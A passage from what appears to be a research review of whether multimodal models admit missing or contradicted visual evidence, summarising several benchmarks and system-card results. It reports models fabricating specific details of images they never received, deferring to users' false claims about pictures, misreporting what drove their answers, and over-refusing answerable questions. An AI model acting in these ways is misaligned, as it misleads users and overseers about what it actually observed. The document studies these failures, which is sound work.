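with a minimum of zero. Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. Correct abstention is the share of unanswerable questions that it declines, and false abstention is the share of answerable ones that it declines. A model that always abstains has an accuracy of zero, and one that never abstains has a second factor of zero, so both score nothing. A perfect model scores 1.

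The best of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292 when the prompt did not mention abstaining. It got 63% of the answerable questions right, declined 49% of the unanswerable ones and falsely declined 1.5%. (The score differs slightly from the product of these averages, 0.30, because Pramono and colleagues calculate it for four groups of questions and then average the results.) GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort was more accurate, at 69%, but declined only 9% of the unanswerable questions and scored 0.057.

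Some answers that count as failures could be honest. If a model says that it isn't sure but the ball probably went left, the graders count this as an answer, even though the model has been open about its uncertainty. Such cases seem to be rare. In a sample of about 100 failures from each of six models, 87–99% contained invented observations. In one video, an object's movement was completely hidden, but Gemini 2.5 Pro described it hitting a wall at 3.2 seconds and bouncing back. In at most 9% of the failures, the model admitted that it couldn't tell and then answered anyway. This is an undercount, since the grading model missed 8 of the 13 such cases that people found in a smaller sample, but it would have to be a very large undercount for such cases to be common.

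The score can also penalize honesty. When the answer was visible, models identified the colour on top of a die only 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. A model that declined to answer because it couldn't make out the colours would be honest but would lose points for false abstention.

Extended reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models declined the unanswerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49% with reasoning and 34% without it, whereas the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined 29% and the ordinary version 38%. In 24% of the sampled failures by the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

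### Are visual gaps harder to notice than impossible wording?

Pramono and colleagues report that the median model noticed impossible questions about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. This gap may not mean that honesty learned from text carries over poorly to video, because many of the impossible questions contain an error that is visible in the text alone. For example, one asks for the weight of the colour red. Qwen3-VL Instruct correctly objected that colours have no weight, which it could have done without the video. When asked about an outcome that the same video didn't show, the model predicted which way a seesaw would tip.

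These two cases test different skills, spotting a nonsensical question and noticing that something is missing from a video. A closer match for the video that stops early would be a written account of the same scene, ending at the same point. If a model declined to answer from the account but not from the video, that would be much better evidence that its honesty in text had failed to carry over.

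The cases with a hidden outcome are a fairer comparison, because the impossible questions paired with them ask for details the video doesn't reveal, rather than containing an obvious error. Pramono and colleagues found that the two refusal rates were much closer in these cases. In their original results, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 15.1% of questions about hidden outcomes and 16.6% of those about unobservable details.

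However, they later found duplicated videos and wrong answers in this part of the benchmark, corrected them and retested the models. They still base the fourfold figure on the original results. In the corrected results, 14 of the 16 models declined the impossible questions more often than the questions about hidden outcomes, typically about three times as often. Obvious wording therefore explains less of the gap than the original results suggest, although questions about unobservable details may still be easier to recognize from their wording.

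Pramono and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Across the whole benchmark, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct abstention rate from 30% to 83%. Its false abstention rate rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%, and its accuracy stayed at 72%. The table shows how often four models correctly declined to answer in the corrected cases.

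| Model | Hidden outcome, no instruction | Impossible detail, no instruction | Hidden outcome, with instruction | Impossible detail, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 41% | 76% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 31% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 11% | 27% | 83% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12% | 39% | 58% | 80% |

With the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro declined more often when a wall hid the outcome than when the question was impossible, so their low rates of declining without it can't have been due mainly to an inability to see that the outcome was hidden. This fits the third of the four possible failures described earlier, in which the model detects the problem but doesn't report it. Probes of three open-weight models also support this explanation. The result is also encouraging for carry-over, because a single sentence of text changed how these models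 reported on video.

The instruction worked less well for Gemma 4 E4B. Its false abstention rate on the same two groups of cases rose from about 4% to 36%, which means much of its apparent improvement came from a general reluctance to answer. The encouraging result for the larger models also came from an instruction, and training may not have the same effect. A model can admit uncertainty when asked without having learned to do so unprompted, as users who don't know to ask would need.

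### Why a gap cannot show what training did

A matched comparison measures a model only once, after all of its training, so it can show that the model behaves differently with text and with images, but not whether honesty training caused the difference, narrowed it or had no effect on it.

Suppose a model's ECE is 0.10 on text and 0.30 on images. Suppose also that its accuracy is the same on both and did not change during honesty training, so accuracy does not confound the comparison. The table gives three hypothetical histories that lead to this result.

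| ECE on text, before and after | ECE on images, before and after | Share of the text gain that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.10 | 0.70 → 0.30 | All of it |
| 0.50 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.30 | Half |
| 0.50 → 0.10 | 0.30 → 0.30 | None |

Finding no gap is just as ambiguous, because a model's developers may have trained it separately on unanswerable questions about images. That is a real possibility for o3 and for the Gemini models that responded well to the instruction.

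IsoBench and TRAPSBench could still provide the before-and-after measurements for a proper test on an open-weight model.

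## What models say when the image is missing or wrong

The main problem with matched comparisons is that most models are less accurate on pictures than on text. Leaving out the image avoids this problem. A model that receives no picture has no basis for describing one, however well it reads pictures, and it can answer honestly just by saying that the picture is missing.

### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0 to measure how often models acknowledge that an image is missing. The test has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including brain scans, skin lesions, birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. Every question asks about an image, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, but the researchers sent only the text. The only instruction they added was "Answer based on the image", which they used where a question could also make sense without one.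 GPT-5 then checked each reply for any mention of the missing image or sign of uncertainty. A reply with neither counted as a mirage.

The average mirage rate was above 60%. A University of Virginia lesson plan on the study gives rates for three models: 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. The last two differ by only ten replies out of 200, which is weak evidence that one is more honest than the other. Some newer models had higher rates than earlier versions.

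The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of 98 people. When the researchers asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle, each with matching anatomical details. When asked about an object in space, GPT-4.1 said it was Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro said Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the Moon. The models gave these answers even though the wording of the questions clearly did not determine them.

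The scoring is crude. A reply that avoided the question without describing anything would count as a mirage, while a detailed invented description with a single "possibly" would count as honest. The first error raises the mirage rate and the second lowers it, but the rates are high enough that neither seems likely to change the overall finding.

Mirages became much more common when Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a type of prompt often used in evaluations, which told the model to base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data". With this prompt, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

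The models noticed missing images more often in their chat apps than when the researchers reached them through the programming interfaces that other software uses. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have extra safeguards. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed the advantage. A low mirage rate in a chat app may therefore reflect the software around the model more than the model's honesty.

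### Telling the model to guess

Models can correctly answer many questions about images they haven't been shown. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 the same multiple-choice questions in two ways, both without the images. In the first, they used the usual prompt, with its instruction to answer from the image. In the second, they added that the image had been removed, and asked for a best guess and the reason for it.

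GPT-5.1 was less accurate in most categories when told that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 30 subjects, it did better with the usual prompt in 23 subjects, worse in five, and the same in two. If the two prompts were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model has two modes. In their account, it relies cautiously on obvious clues in the question when told to guess. When it behaves as if it has an image, it also uses subtler patterns, such as regularities in how the question writers chose their wrong answers. This may be right, but the added sentence did more than inform the model about the image. The phrase "best guess" could also have led it to reason less about each question. The comparison covers only one model, and a fairer version would tell it that the image is missing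 but ask it to reason as carefully as usual.

Honesty need not lower accuracy. The question was worded the same both times, so the model could have used every clue in it while making clear that it hadn't seen the image. But if developers reward only correct answers, and a model gets more of them by behaving as though it can see, training could favour mirages.

Four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, when Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks. This figure overstates how much of the score comes from the wording of the questions, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model gets 70% of yes/no questions right with the images, random guessing would preserve about 71% of that score.

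Lucky guesses can be taken into account for GPT-5.1 on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question. The model got 65.5% right with images and 43.9% without, and random guessing would get 20%. It therefore kept

(43.9 − 20) / (65.5 − 20) = 0.53,

or about half, of its advantage over guessing. That is still a lot for a model that couldn't see the scans.

The same correction applies to the researchers' method for cleaning up benchmarks. They discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed 74–77% of the questions on three benchmarks. But three models guessing independently at random would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of five-option questions, so a model can't necessarily work out every discarded question from the text.

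### A chest X-ray champion that never saw an X-ray

Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model on the text of 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Using only the wording of the questions, the model beat leading multimodal models and outperformed the average radiologist by more than 10%.

The comparison with radiologists is an unfair test of medical skill. The model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and the radiologists presumably had not. It had learned patterns in how people and programs wrote the questions, and those patterns would be useless in a clinic.

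The model also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so a correct answer with a plausible account of an X-ray is not evidence that a model looked at one. In the terms used earlier, this model was often truthful, but its descriptions of X-rays could not be honest reports. It would have scored highly on honesty tests that only check whether answers are correct.

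### Dishonesty, a fair assumption or a bad prompt?

Inventing a licence plate number is dishonest whatever the reason, because the model has no information to support it, but that alone doesn't make it a lie.

When a user asks about "this X-ray" and no image arrives, a model can reasonably accept that the user meant to send one. That supports asking for the image again, or perhaps making some general remarks about such X-rays, but not reporting a particular finding, let alone a number plate. The best defence of models that do report such details is that they assume the upload worked, because the question implies that there is an image and in ordinary training examples there always was one.

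The prompt is more to blame in some experiments than in others. When Gemini 3 Pro produced its alarming diagnoses for five kinds of medical image, every prompt falsely stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis in a marked field. This could easily happen in practice if software records an attachment that then fails to load, but a person given the same false information might also be slow to object.

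Most Phantom-0 questions came with no such statement, and the rate was still above 60%. The prompts seem to strengthen the models' existing habit of accepting a question's premise and carrying on. On this view, a mirage is a failure of honesty without intent to deceive, and a developer could reduce it by changing the prompt or the training.

### Mirages and hallucinations

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations by what the model gets wrong. A hallucinating model understands its task but adds unsupported details, while in a mirage the model is wrong about the situation itself. People usually identify a hallucination by finding something false, but a mirage can be correct in every detail, as the chest X-ray model shows.

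The best objection to this distinction is that the model may be doing the same thing in both cases, with only the user's input differing. Suppose a model receives a photograph of a kitchen, ignores it, and reports a kettle because kitchens usually have one. If the photograph shows no kettle, this is a hallucination. If the upload fails and the model reports a kettle for the same reason, it is a mirage, and fixing the shared cause would fix both errors.

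The first case is also hard to detect. Ben-Levi and colleagues point out that when an image is present, no one can tell from the output alone whether the model relied on it, so they have to infer this by comparing the model's replies with and without the image.

Even so, the distinction is useful for measuring honesty. A model that falsely reports a kettle in a photograph of a kitchen may have honestly misread a toaster, but a model given no photograph had nothing to misread. Software can also check for a missing image before the model answers, which is easier than checking whether a reported kettle is really in the photograph.

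### Blank pictures and wrong pictures

A wrong image is a harder test than a missing one, because the model has to look at it to tell that it is wrong. *Detect Before You Leap* tested 14 models on about 19,000 question-image pairs. Like Ahmed and colleagues, the researchers paired each question with the right image and three unsuitable ones: another from the same field, one from a different field and a black image.

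The researchers used two prompts: one asked for a direct answer, and the other also asked the model to label the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank. They report mirages as a share of all cases, including those with the right image, so the highest possible figure is 75%. The table converts their figures for five models into shares of the unsuitable images only.

| Model | Answered when asked directly | Accepted the image when asked to label it |
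|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% | 81% |

The two columns use slightly different measures. In the first, GPT-4o mini judged whether a free-form reply expressed uncertainty, and in the second, the researchers used the model's own label. But the gap between the columns is so large for the first four models that the change of measure probably can't explain it. These models could usually recognize an unsuitable image, but they rarely mentioned it unless the prompt raised the question. Pramono and colleagues found much the same with hidden outcomes in videos.

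Gemma 3 4B improved much less, which suggests that it often couldn't detect that the image was wrong. Phi-3.5-Vision accepted only 12% of unsuitable images with the second prompt, but it did so by labelling nearly everything as unrelated, including the right images, so a low acceptance rate isn't always a good sign.

Some answers counted as mirages here are honest. Suppose the question is whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, and the X-ray belongs to another patient. If neither the question nor the image identifies the patient, the model has no way to detect the mix-up and does nothing wrong by accurately reporting what the X-ray shows. The researchers acknowledge that some same-field images may happen to fit the question. They also built an automatic detector that scores how well the question matches the image, but on one set of chest X-rays, the match score was no better than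 chance at identifying the swaps.

Even if Claude Opus 4.8 answered every question that came with an image from the same field, and all of those answers were honest, it must still have answered about 65% of the questions that came with a black image or an image from a different field. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 95%.

Across all the tests, the detector let through only 10% of unsuitable images. It compares the question with the image using a vision model separate from the model that will answer. Asadi and colleagues describe another external check, in a companion system for heart images. It compares a model's answers with those the model would give without the image, and it reduced the system's mirage rate to zero. Checks like these make a product safer without making the model inside it more honest. Ahmed and colleagues tried to change the model itself by training it to decline.

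### Diagnoses based on age, sex and race

Mirage rates can differ from those seen in Phantom-0. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports on a study by Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University. Vohra asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about chest X-rays, brain scans and skin images on behalf of 12 simulated patients, without attaching any images. In about 82% of nearly 11,700 replies, the models declined because there was no image, and in the other 18% they invented a diagnosis.

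The difference between above 60% and 18% doesn't show that models improved, because Vohra asked only medical questions, where models may be more careful, and used different prompts. The 18% is also an average, and rates varied widely. When a 65-year-old white man asked about a mole, Claude named melanoma in nearly every response. For chest X-rays, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients. Because the overall rate was 18%, these figures must either come from unusually bad combinations of model, patient and type of image, or count only the replies that gave a diagnosis.

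The models had only a few words about each patient, so differences between the patients' diagnoses must have come from those words. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, and a model could honestly mention this as background while asking for the X-ray. Presenting sarcoidosis as a finding makes a weak statistical hint look like evidence, and a patient of another race with the same X-ray might get a different diagnosis.

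### Do explanations admit that something was missing?

A user could ask the model whether it had everything it needed, but Javadov and colleagues' results are discouraging, and not only for the film posters and network-flow problems described earlier. Across their four tasks, supplying the missing input changed more answers than the models had predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and condition. In the other two, no answers changed.

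One driving task used photographs from the six cameras around a car. The models saw only three views, and the prompt named the missing ones. Supplying those changed a median of 28.7% of answers, whereas the median predicted change was below 10% on every task. The driving task has only 55 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the task is useful because the models were told which views they lacked.

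The models' explanations were also unreliable when the models had both inputs. In 48.8% of cases on the film task, they reported that the plot summary alone would have led to the same answer, but the researchers found this was true in only 25.5%. In 38% of cases, neither the summary nor the poster alone produced the same answer, but the models acknowledged this only 14.3% of the time.

Two features of the study may make the models look worse than they are. A film's genres had to match exactly, so adding one genre to a list of four counted as a changed answer. The prompt also told models that it was normal to repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this hint for two models, the median predicted change on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across all four alternative wordings they tried, the models still predicted too little change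 in 52 of 64 comparisons.

Asking about the evidence therefore helped much less here than in *Detect Before You Leap*, perhaps because the tasks differ. A model can recognize a black rectangle by looking at it, but to know whether an unseen poster matters, it has to predict how it would respond to the poster. It is easier to get a model to admit that an image is missing than to get a reliable account of how much that matters.

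### What developers have reported

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that used questions about scientific charts from the CharXiv benchmark, with all the charts removed. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive replies 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3.

This large improvement probably came from training that the system card describes. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle such as no network access, some involved broken tools, and some were requests with important content removed, such as a question about an image that wasn't there. That last kind of task is very nearly what the test measures. The result therefore suggests that direct training on missing images works, but it can't show that honesty learned from text carries over to them.

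The same system card includes a broader test, AbstentionBench, which measures how often a model declines questions it can't properly answer because they are vague, badly posed or have no known answer. GPT-5 recognized 53% of them, up from 44% for o3. This 9-point gain is much smaller than the 78-point gain on missing charts, which may be partly because a badly posed question is harder to notice than a missing chart. But if the training had instilled a general habit of checking whether a question has an answer, the gain would probably have been larger.

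The low rate on charts also didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives these deception rates for the reasoning versions of two later models.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Sample of real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

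OpenAI attributes the rise on missing charts partly to strict prompt formats, such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of declining to answer. GPT-5.1 was no more deceptive with the strict format than with the lenient one, which weakens the argument that the prompt forced an answer by leaving no room for a caveat. The rate for GPT-5.2 also rose by 20 points with the lenient format, which OpenAI's explanation does not cover.

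These figures are some of the most informative available on whether models that are more honest in general are also more honest about images. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, deception in real conversations fell by about four fifths, while deception about missing charts rose. A newer model can evidently be more honest overall without being more honest when an image is missing. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate text from images, because real conversations can include images, and OpenAI counted many other kinds of deception in them, such as false claims about using tools. GPT-5.2 is also a year old, so these rates may not apply to current models.

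OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with those from Phantom-0, where GPT-5.1 produced mirages 81% of the time. OpenAI tested the reasoning version, while Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT models with reasoning switched off, and the two tests used different questions. Perhaps training with missing inputs taught the models to detect a missing chart but not a missing image of a crowd or bird, or perhaps they detect missing images only when they reason first. Running both tests on the same version of one model would help settle this.

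Some of the weakness may not be specific to images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asks for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations and is worse at seeking information that may be missing. A model that is less likely to ask a patient about a missing symptom may also be less likely to ask for a missing scan.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on a broader category, "input hallucinations". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of that card, describes these as cases where Claude misrepresents its own context, by claiming to have tools it lacks or by inventing content from missing inputs. Inventing the contents of an image that failed to upload would fit this description, and so would inventing the contents of a missing text document. A single score for both would not help much in measuring carry-over, because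 a model could do well by noticing missing documents while still describing missing images. Separate scores would provide one of the matched comparisons that carry-over research needs.

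## Questions the image cannot answer, and text that contradicts it

It is harder to notice that a photograph doesn't contain the answer than to notice that there is no photograph. A picture of elephants at a waterhole doesn't show why they gathered there, so a model that gives a reason is guessing, even if it describes the elephants perfectly.

### MoHoBench

Zhu and colleagues built MoHoBench from 2,334 images and four types of question. Some questions need background that the picture can't supply, like the one about the elephants. Some have a false premise, such as a blizzard in a scene without snow. Others are too vague, referring to "the thing" without specifying which. The largest group asks for opinions, for instance whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of all living things.

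The 28 models in this July 2025 study refused 21.3% of the questions on average, from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama 3.2 90B. The graders defined refusal fairly broadly, counting replies that pointed out that the picture shows no blizzard or said that a question is philosophical and has no settled answer.

Even so, 21.3% is not an estimate of how often models decline unanswerable questions in ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues had four models write nearly 800,000 questions, gave them to five strong models, and kept only those that at least three of the five tried to answer. This removed the questions that most of the five correctly declined. It also meant that these five models, all of which are among the 28, could not have averaged a refusal rate above 40% on the remaining questions in the filtering round, however honest they were.

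The opinion questions are a bigger problem, because answering them is probably not dishonest. If a user asks whether a savannah scene evokes interconnectedness, a model that says yes and points to the animals sharing the water is offering an interpretation, and no missing fact would settle the question. Presenting that interpretation as the photographer's intention would be dishonest, but a refusal rate can't show whether a model did this.

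Opinion questions make up a third of the benchmark, and most models refused fewer than 5% of them. A model that refused 21.3% of all questions and 5% of the opinion questions must have refused about 29% of the rest. It would be better to score the opinion questions separately, especially since Zhu and colleagues then train models to refuse all four types of question, which could teach a model to withhold harmless opinions.

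### Does a model notice that a picture is poor?

Zhu and colleagues also degraded 250 of the images, with 1,000 questions, in three ways. Two versions had random speckle (Poisson or Gaussian noise). The third had lower contrast, with each pixel keeping only a fifth of its difference from the average brightness. They tested five models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. Noise generally made the models refuse less, and Gaussian noise had the larger effect. Lower contrast made some models refuse slightly less and others noticeably more.

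Because the questions were already unanswerable, a worse picture should only give the model more reason to decline. Refusing less is therefore a change in the wrong direction, and it is what one would expect if the backbone fails to detect that the picture has lost detail. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can still make out parts of a noisy picture and mistakes this for understanding it, whereas a picture with very low contrast is closer to a blank one.

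A less damning explanation is that a model may trust the user too much when noise keeps it from checking a question's premise. To reject a question about a blizzard, for example, it has to see that there is no snow. It should still say that the picture is too noisy to tell, but accepting the premise would not mean that it grows more confident as the evidence gets worse. Results for each type of question would help separate the two explanations, but Zhu and colleagues break down only the contrast results. In those, refusals fell only for opinion questions, which hardly depend on the details of a picture.

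A more direct test would start with questions that can be answered from a clear picture, then gradually add noise to the picture. As the noise increases, accuracy falls, and a model that notices the noise should state less confidence or decline to answer more often. The text version could delete more and more words from a written description.

### Benchmarks that penalize false abstention

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) came before MoHoBench but doesn't reward a model for refusing everything. It makes about 2,000 multiple-choice questions unsolvable by removing the correct option, swapping in options that don't fit the question, or pairing the question with the wrong image. Each altered question has an ordinary counterpart, and a model gets full credit only if it answers the ordinary one correctly and declines the altered one. The scoring method now matters more than the results because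 the models tested are old.

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 multiple-choice questions about photographs. The last option is always "none of the above", which is correct for 14.6% of the questions. The current version covers 27 models, some from 2026.

| Model | Right answer, when it was listed | "None of the above", when correct | "None of the above", when wrong |
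|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6% | 51.8% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.6% | 47.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 38.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.0% | 34.6% | 1.6% |
| Cambrian | 53.9% | 65.3% | 28.6% |

Qwen3-VL-235B was the most accurate of the 27 models on questions that had a right answer, but it usually picked a wrong answer on questions that had none. Cambrian appears good at rejecting questions with no right answer, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the questions that had one.

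However, "none of the above" is a claim that the other four options are false, not an admission that the model can't tell, and a model can get that wrong by misreading the picture. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL reported a sandwich on a table where there was a loaf of bread. That could well be an honest mistake, so HumbleBench measures both honesty and how accurately a model reads images. One variant avoids this problem by replacing every photograph with random noise. The 20 open models that Tong and colleagues tested on it still picked a specific answer 46% of the time. Results varied widely, with Qwen2.5-VL choosing "none of the above" for 91% of the noise images and VILA1.5 for 13%.

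Tong and colleagues also report that people are considerably better than models at rejecting unsupported options. Five people correctly chose "none of the above" 67.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the best model on the same questions. But each person saw only eight such questions, so the difference is six answers out of 40. On a larger set, where every listed option was wrong, people scored 62% and the open models averaged 24%. The gap is convincing for most of the models, though GLM-4.1V-Thinking scored 61%.

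The most useful experiment added an instruction to choose "none of the above" when the visual evidence was insufficient. Across the 20 open models, correct use of that option rose from 25.7% to 37.4%, but incorrect use rose from 5.2% to 11.2%. The models might have become better at spotting unsupported options, or merely readier to reject everything. To find out, Tong and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

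d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate here is how often a model chooses "none of the above" when that is correct, and the false-alarm rate is how often it does so when that is wrong. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. For the average rates above, d′ is −0.65 + 1.62 = 0.97 without the instruction and −0.32 + 1.22 = 0.90 with it. Tong and colleagues calculated d′ for each model and also found no improvement on average. The instruction made the models choose "none of the above" more often but did not make them better at distinguishing when it was correct.

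Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, got a more encouraging result. They collected 2,079 questions about exam diagrams and long documents, and made 45% of them unanswerable, for example by hiding the page with the answer. One prompt allowed models to decline, and another warned them of consequences for wrong answers. The table shows the results for documents, with false abstention rates calculated from the overall abstention rates in the paper.

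| Model | Correct abstention, no warning | Correct abstention, warning | False abstention, no warning | False abstention, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 71% | 2% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 54% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4% | 38% | 1% | 7% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.9, so the warning did more than make it cautious. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models have signs of uncertainty they don't normally express. Pramono and colleagues' video results, where one sentence in the prompt made a large difference, are consistent with this. The cautious instruction in HumbleBench may have failed because many of the models were small and old, or because a hidden page is easier to notice than a sandwich that is really a loaf.

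Even with the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 29% of the unanswerable document questions. In a test without the warning, Madhusudhan and colleagues had a second copy of the model check the first one's answers. Correct abstention rose to 85%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 67% to 46%. No setup they tried scored above 65% on both measures.

Models were much better at noticing obvious gaps than less obvious problems. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 86% of the document questions when evidence was missing, but only 38% when the researchers had added a note that contradicted the document. On the exam diagrams, it declined 79% of questions reworded to be unanswerable, but only 26% of those where the researchers had cropped or masked the picture. Some of the apparent failures are debatable, because the documents with contradictory notes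 still contained correct and complete evidence. A model could reasonably answer from the document, ideally while mentioning the conflict.

*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark by a different team from MoHoBench's, tests whether models can still answer when a question is flawed. It contains more than 41,000 pairs of images and questions. The unanswerable questions don't include matters of opinion. The answerable ones have a false premise that doesn't affect the answer, a second part that the image can't answer, or an image that doesn't match the rest of the question but still shows the relevant fact.

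The table gives scores out of 100 for open-ended questions, averaged over the different kinds. Each score combines how often the model did the right thing with judge models' ratings of its reasoning.

| Model | Unanswerable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 69 | 73 |
| o1 | 52 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 48 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 45 |

The last two rows are hard to believe. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly below LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, on the answerable open-ended questions, but it scored 81 on the yes/no versions. A problem with collecting or grading the longer answers seems more likely than a real weakness of that size. False abstentions and wrong answers also both count as failures on answerable questions, so the scores can't be used to tell them apart.

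MMOOC also added Gaussian noise to the images in answerable questions, a test MoHoBench could not run because all its questions are unanswerable. The performance of o1 dropped only slightly, but MMOOC measured accuracy and reasoning quality, so the result doesn't show whether o1 became less confident as the images got worse.

None of these benchmarks comes with matched text versions of its questions. HumbleBench might be the easiest to convert, because Tong and colleagues generated its questions from written lists of the objects in each photograph and the relations between them. A model could receive the list instead of the photograph and choose from the same five options.

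### When a user or a caption contradicts the picture

Sometimes the picture answers the question, but the accompanying text contradicts it. A model shouldn't always trust the picture over the text, since a caption or a medical record may be right about something the picture shows poorly. But it shouldn't claim to have seen something it only read in the text.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, began with 920 multiple-choice questions about photographs that all of the 11 models tested had answered correctly. They then told each model that a wrong answer was right, for instance that a flying bird was sitting. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the messages in four styles: plain insistence, an argument from supposed details of the picture, a claim of expertise, and an emotional appeal. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept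 84.6% of its correct answers, GPT-4o kept 69.9%, and GPT-4o mini kept 16.3%.

This test has an advantage over most others because the models had already shown they could read the pictures. The two most resistant models gave up correct answers most often when the user simply insisted. GPT-4o kept only 26% of its correct answers under insistence, compared with 80–87% under the other three styles. Insistence adds no information about the picture, so this looks more like deference than a reasoned change of mind.

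The experiment may have encouraged deference, though. Zhang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning and restricted the answer format, which made it hard for a model to reply that it still saw a flying bird but understood that the user disagreed. Reminding four of the models to check the image raised their average accuracy by only 4 to 9 points.

The main experiments did not measure how well the same models resist false claims about text, so they cannot show whether honesty training carries over from text to images. A model that gives in about a photograph might give in just as easily about a paragraph. One way to test this would be to replace each photograph with an accurate description and keep the same messages. If GPT-4o mini still abandoned most of its answers, the weakness would lie in how it responds to users rather than in how it handles images.

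Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested how a single false sentence supplied as context affects a model's answers about a picture. They used 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense, and the false sentence supported the commonsense answer. GPT-5.1 got 26.3% right from the picture alone and 7.9% with the false sentence, although the prompt told it to give priority to the picture. It adopted the false claim in 92% of cases.

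GPT-5.1's score rose to 84.2% when it had to describe the picture before seeing the sentence and then weigh the two in a second step. With the same two steps but the sentence visible from the start, it scored 63.7%. Evidently the model could get much of the necessary information from the picture, but the false sentence kept that information out of its answers. In the second step, the model was also told to favour a confident description over the sentence, which may explain part of the improvement.

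These figures depend heavily on which model wrote the false sentences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the originals. When Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% without the two-step procedure. The other five models did better with the original false sentences than with no text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.6% to 52.3%. GPT-5.1 did worse with a true sentence (17.8%) than with none. Even a false sentence may help a model work out what a question is about, so these scores don't cleanly measure deference.

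Lai and Huang compared giving models a picture with false text to giving them the picture alone. Their main experiments had no condition in which the true evidence was also text, so they can't show whether GPT-5.1 resists false claims better when that evidence is text than when it is a picture. The MASK benchmark measures honesty under pressure in text, but its questions are different, so its scores can't substitute for the missing condition.

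### Can a model tell what it saw from what it read?

To report honestly that a picture shows something, a model has to keep track of where its information came from. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) tested this in 11 open models by pairing each picture with a caption for a different scene, then asking either what was in the picture or what was in the caption. They scored the models by selectivity, the share of valid answers that came from the requested source minus the share that came from the other. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignored which source it was asked about would score 0.

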